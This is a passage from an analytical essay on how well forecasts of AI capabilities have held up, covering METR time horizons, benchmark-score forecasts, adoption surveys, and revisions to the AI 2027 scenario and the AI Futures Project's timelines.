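Surveys of ordinary companies show much less change. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) cites a Census Bureau survey in which the share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At its recent trend, the ECI would have risen by about ten points in that time, equivalent to two doublings of the time horizon. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was unchanged at 37%.

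Both surveys could miss a large change, since a firm that goes from one chatbot to a thousand agents counts as a user both times. Competition may also force companies to pass savings on to customers before they show up as profit. Even so, the McKinsey result is what we would expect if companies had passed the threshold for using agents but were still saving little time with them, or if manual steps were slowing the rest of the process. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy because companies had to change their procedures and culture first.

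A threshold can explain both a surge at Anthropic and flat profits elsewhere, so it is too flexible an explanation if people propose it only after seeing the result. The idea is useful in forecasting only if someone says beforehand where the threshold is.

### Can forecasters see a threshold coming?

Forecasters can predict a sudden change in usefulness if they know the success rate at which it happens. For office work, the checking times in GDPval imply that delegation starts to save time at a success rate of 27% and halves the working time at 77%. Patwardhan and colleagues also found that the scores of OpenAI's models on these tasks were rising roughly in a straight line, so a forecaster could extend that line to estimate when it would reach each level. The estimate would apply only to well-specified tasks that need no conversation with colleagues, because GDPval leaves out other kinds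 of office work.

Forecasters can know the threshold and still misjudge when AI will reach it. AISI's simulated attack always had 32 steps, so what counted as finishing it was clear from the start. But in November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of security tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had revised that to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. Even if a forecaster had known exactly which score on Epoch AI's security index was enough to finish the attack, and Mythos Preview had only just reached that score, the trend would have predicted a date seven months too late. AISI says it can't tell from its evidence when AI will reach any particular threshold.

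People can also choose the wrong threshold. *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* (Karnofsky, 2025) describes a test in which a program has to work out what a pronoun refers to, such as whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase. A 2016 contest offered a prize for scoring 90%, about the human level, and the best entrants barely beat chance. AI systems passed 90% by 2019, but researchers worried that the systems had exploited quirks in the questions.

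Nobody had a suitable benchmark curve on which to mark the point where models became useful for finding software flaws. Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for finding flaws in source code that the best models hadn't already saturated. The security company AISLE claims that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. If so, models may have become good enough earlier, with the surge coming when companies paid for a large search. Anthropic's capacity plan suggests that the threshold for coding agents also became clear only after customers had passed it.

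Thresholds are therefore easiest to forecast for repeated, well-defined work where someone has timed both doing the task and checking the result, and hardest for uses that nobody has tried at scale. Karnofsky argues that many risks from AI can't be observed yet but could appear quickly, so governments that wait until the risks are well understood may wait too long.

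## How earlier extrapolations turned out

Forecasters have extended these curves for long enough that some of their predictions can be compared with results. The simplest comparison uses METR's 50% horizon. Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic released on 24 February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes on TH1.1, and Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days later. At METR's long-run doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, the horizon should have grown to

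$$60 \times 2^{346/207} \approx 191 \text{ minutes} \approx 3.2 \text{ hours}$$

A doubling every four months would have given about 7 hours. METR measured about 12 hours, which corresponds to a doubling every 3.2 months.

The seven-month forecast is below METR's interval for Opus 4.6, which runs from 5 to 66 hours, and the four-month forecast is inside it. But this result depends on the starting point. If Sonnet 3.7's true horizon was 106 minutes, the upper end of its own interval, the seven-month rate gives 5.6 hours for Opus 4.6, which is just inside. If the forecasts start from GPT-5's 214 minutes in August 2025 instead, the seven-month rate gives 6.6 hours and the four-month rate gives 10, and both are inside. The long-run seven-month rate was probably too slow for this period, but one comparison can't show what the right rate was.

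In April 2025 the AI Futures Project argued that horizons might be doubling faster than every seven months. A few days later, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Futures*, OpenAI's newest models matched the faster curve that the group had predicted. This was a genuine prediction, but it came only days before the result and covered one company's models.

### Forecasts of agents' benchmark scores

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, used a more formal method to predict scores about a year ahead. They compared six ways of forecasting the best model's score on a benchmark. Two go directly from training compute or release date to the score along an S-shaped curve. The other four first predict a measure of general ability $z$, then convert it into a score:

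$$z = cx + d \qquad\qquad \text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(ez + f)}}$$

Here $x$ is the release date or the logarithm of compute, and $c$, $d$, $e$ and $f$ are fitted constants. For $z$ they tried the first combined test score from Ruan and colleagues' method and a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers.

They tested the methods on 38 existing models, sorted into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The table gives the typical error, in percentage points, for the best models on six ordinary benchmarks.

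| Route to the score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through combined test score | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date predicted performance better than compute whenever the forecast used a measure of general ability as an intermediate step. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that release dates are useful because they reflect better algorithms as well as larger training runs. The backtest only weakly supports a forecast a year ahead, because some of its test periods lasted just two months and none of the six benchmarks tested agents.

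For agents, they predicted Elo ratings from release dates and then benchmark scores from Elo, because developers publish release dates and nearly all frontier models have Elo ratings. They made separate forecasts for a simple scaffold and for the best reported scaffolds. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple scaffold and 62% with the best public one.

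| Benchmark | January 2026, simple scaffold | January 2026, best scaffold | Forecast date for a strong score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench (security) | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench (human experts = 1) | 0.73 | | 1 in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

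In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, six points below the higher forecast and far above the lower one. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method might be too conservative because nearly all their data predated reasoning models.

The remaining six points may have had little to do with ability. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of these, or about 82, had tests that reject correct solutions. A model that solved every problem correctly, without having seen the expected answers, might therefore score no higher than 84%. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which would raise scores without any gain in skill. The forecast was close to the actual score, but the score was a poor measure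 of how well agents fix bugs.

### What human forecasters expected

Forecasters can allow for changes that a fitted trend line leaves out, and in 2025 many expected some acceleration. Late that year, when METR's longest published horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, about a dozen METR employees answered an informal poll about the record at the end of 2026. On average they gave a 68% chance that it would exceed 16 hours and a 29% chance that it would exceed 32, provided METR still reported a similar measure. Extending the seven-month trend gave only about 10 hours. METR later estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more and GPT-6 Astra's at about 40, though it measured Astra on a new task suite. The poll wasn't badly wrong, since events with a 29% chance happen often, but its respondents had thought slower progress more likely.

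Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, gave a more detailed prediction on 14 January 2026. Her median for the time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40. She withdrew the prediction within weeks, after METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours. *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) explains that she didn't take that estimate literally. She gave more weight to the 19 software tasks in the suite that take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. Agents had also written a C compiler and a web browser from very precise specifications, which would take a person weeks or months. She now guessed that the horizon would be more than 100 hours by the end of the year.

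Cotra's new guess may prove too high. GPT-6 Astra reached 40 hours in September, which is at the top of the range she withdrew. At one doubling every four months, that would grow to about 80 hours by the end of December. The comparison is rough because the task suite changed, but her first forecast might prove as accurate as the correction.

Cotra also questioned whether time horizons make sense for very long tasks. Teams routinely split a year-long project among several people, though they can't usefully split the debugging of one failed test. If agents could divide large projects in the same way, an agent that reliably completed 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size, and its horizon in single-person hours would rise sharply. She doubts that this would fully work, since splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. A forecast of the horizon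 could therefore be wrong by a large factor even if the forecaster judged agents' ability correctly.

Larger panels have also been too cautious about benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests. In 2026 it concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Assuming artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives this century, the experts' median date for it was 2050. The survey's definition of AGI requires AI to outperform nearly all professionals at nearly all desk work. The experts' low forecasts of benchmark scores are a reason to expect AGI earlier than 2050, but how much earlier depends on how well those scores measure professional work.

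Forecasters on the site Metaculus pushed their predicted dates for general AI later even as benchmark scores kept rising. By July 2026, they expected the first general AI system in October 2032. Scores can exceed expectations while the predicted dates move later if people learn that high scores require less general ability than they had thought.

### *AI 2027* against events

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known forecast of this kind. In its scenario, agents improve gradually through 2026, speed up AI research substantially in 2027 and pass human level around the middle of that year. The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians were later. This is consistent, because if 2027 has a 20% chance and each later year has a somewhat smaller one, the median falls around 2030. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's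 own median had already moved from 2027 to 2028 before publication, and the scenario was at roughly the 80th percentile for speed, meaning there was about a one-in-five chance of progress at least that fast.

Kokotajlo's reputation rested partly on *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario he wrote in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, judges it mostly right. It put American restrictions on chip exports to China in 2024 and AI's first victory over people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022. The wave of AI propaganda it predicted didn't arrive. Alexander isn't a neutral judge, because he helped Kokotajlo write *AI 2027*. People also noticed the 2021 scenario because it had done well, and there is no similar review of the failed forecasts they forgot.

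The first checks of *AI 2027* were favourable. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that essentially all the events expected by August 2025 had happened by the end of September, and noted that these were the easiest predictions to verify. Five months of predicted progress had taken about six months, so progress was running at about five-sixths of the predicted pace.

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project (2026) graded progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and it later raised the figure to about 75%. At 65%, the events that the scenario puts in June 2027 would happen around August 2028. At 75%, they would happen in early 2028.

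The average combines very different results. Second Thoughts points out that the 65% came mainly from benchmark scores and data centre construction. By the forecasters' own estimate, AI's speedup of AI research was only 17% of what they had predicted for that date. Revenue was at 80% of the prediction, and one of the graders replied that it had since overtaken the forecast. In early 2026, then, the scenario was fairly accurate about construction and benchmark scores but badly wrong about how much the models would help researchers.

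The indicator that was weakest in February was the strongest by November. Lifland and colleagues take METR's assessment of Anthropic to mean that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times its earlier rate, which would put this indicator five months ahead of *AI 2027*. AI's contribution may have grown that quickly in 2026. It is also possible that the February estimate was too low because it came from outside Anthropic, or that the November estimate was too high because it rests largely on confidential data. Naam finds that real work at OpenAI fell further behind the scenario between June and October.

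### Dates that moved in both directions

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts several times since *AI 2027*, changing both the dates and the milestone. The earlier revisions are about when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers, and the latest is about when a superhuman AI researcher will.

| Revision | Milestone | Change | Main reason |
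|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | 3 to 5 years later | Less help from AI expected before full automation |
| April 2026 | Automated coder (Kokotajlo) | From late 2029 to mid-2028 | Three months of new evidence |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | Slightly earlier | New methods, using programmers' productivity and revenue |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher (Lifland) | From about 2030 to 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

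The first change, described in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), came from a new model rather than a missed prediction. Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, treated the group's later dates as a refutation and wrote that AGI would not arrive during Donald Trump's second term. A year later the dates had moved most of the way back. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, objected that press reports about the changes contained substantial errors. Both changes were in what the forecasters expected, not in what happened, so neither shows whether a 2027 forecast was true.

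The forecast moved partly because the model is sensitive to assumptions that the data barely constrain. A critique reproduced by Longterm Wiki found that changing one constant could move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The constant sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the last. Suppose the next doubling takes four months. Ten doublings, about a thousandfold increase, would take 40 months if each took equally long, 26 months if each were 10% quicker than the one before, and 64 months if each were 10% slower. The data on past horizons are too noisy to distinguish these cases. Partly for this reason, Lifland and colleagues began in August to prefer extrapolating how much AI speeds up programmers.

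The August model soon did badly. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, it gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November. When METR's report seemed to show that speedup, the group dropped the model's forecast and tried several others. Extending Anthropic's figures for automated research put the superhuman researcher in late 2027, and extending staff's estimates of their own productivity put it in mid-2028. Keeping only the runs of the old model that matched METR's estimate gave a median of February 2027. The group settled on 2027 for the superhuman researcher and gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

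These methods agree fairly well, but most of them depend on Anthropic's data or on METR's reading of it, so an error in either would move several of the dates together.

A forecaster should also be more doubtful of a report if its result is surprising. Suppose METR had an 80% chance of finding a speed-up of this size if it was real, and a 10% chance of finding one if it wasn't. Someone who fully trusted the August model's 4% estimate would then raise it only to 25%. The group revised its estimate by much more, so it must have lost confidence in its model. It says it hasn't yet found where the model went wrong.

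Anthropic's redactions make it hard for outsiders to judge whether that was reasonable. Mother Jones reports that Cotra, who is among the most alarmed, told readers the debate urgently needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

Forecasters reacted differently to the same news. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi. Mowshowitz argues that most of those who changed their forecasts in November should have done so months earlier, when AI companies were already describing faster progress. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

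### Where the errors were

Forecasts of benchmark results for 2025 and 2026 erred mostly in the rate of improvement, which they usually put too low. This was true of the seven-month trend, the METR poll and the Forecasting Research Institute's panels. Such errors grow over longer periods, as happened with Cotra's 2020 estimate of when transformative AI would arrive, which she based on the amount of computation it might need. Alexander finds in a retrospective, quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, that she was close on companies' spending and the price of computation. But she assumed, mainly from one study of a single image-recognition task, that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, the first rate makes computation 3.7 times as productive and the second about 240 times.

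Forecasts of practical effects, by contrast, were too high. *AI 2027* overestimated how much agents would help researchers by early 2026, although its forecasts of benchmarks and investment were reasonably good. A forecaster who assumes faster growth to avoid underestimating benchmark scores will overestimate practical effects even more, unless the link between scores and real work also improves.

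Forecasts of general AI or a superhuman researcher can't yet be scored, because their dates haven't come, but we can see how much forecasters revise them. In 2026, Lifland's median shifted by about three years after a single report, and he had published his previous forecast less than three months earlier. A date that unstable is little help in choosing a year to plan for, though it may still be a fair summary of the evidence at the time of the forecast.

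The successful forecasts are weaker evidence for extrapolation than they would be if they were independent. If a good method gets a one-year forecast right 90% of the time and a poor one 50%, five independent successes would multiply the odds that the method is good by $1.8^5$, or about 19. But if all five succeeded because reasoning models improved quickly in 2025, they are closer to one success, which would multiply the odds by 1.8. METR's horizon, SWE-bench and Epoch AI's index all measure the same few companies' models, mainly on tasks that a program can score, so their results tend to rise together. Similarly, one unexpected change in training could have caused most of the forecasts that were too low, and such a change may not happen again.

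The November forecasts should be a more demanding test because they concern research rather than benchmark scores and most of their dates fall within two years. They may still be hard to grade. They are conditional on nobody deliberately slowing development, and several companies now say they want to slow it. Companies are also unlikely to test whether they still need their researchers by dismissing them.
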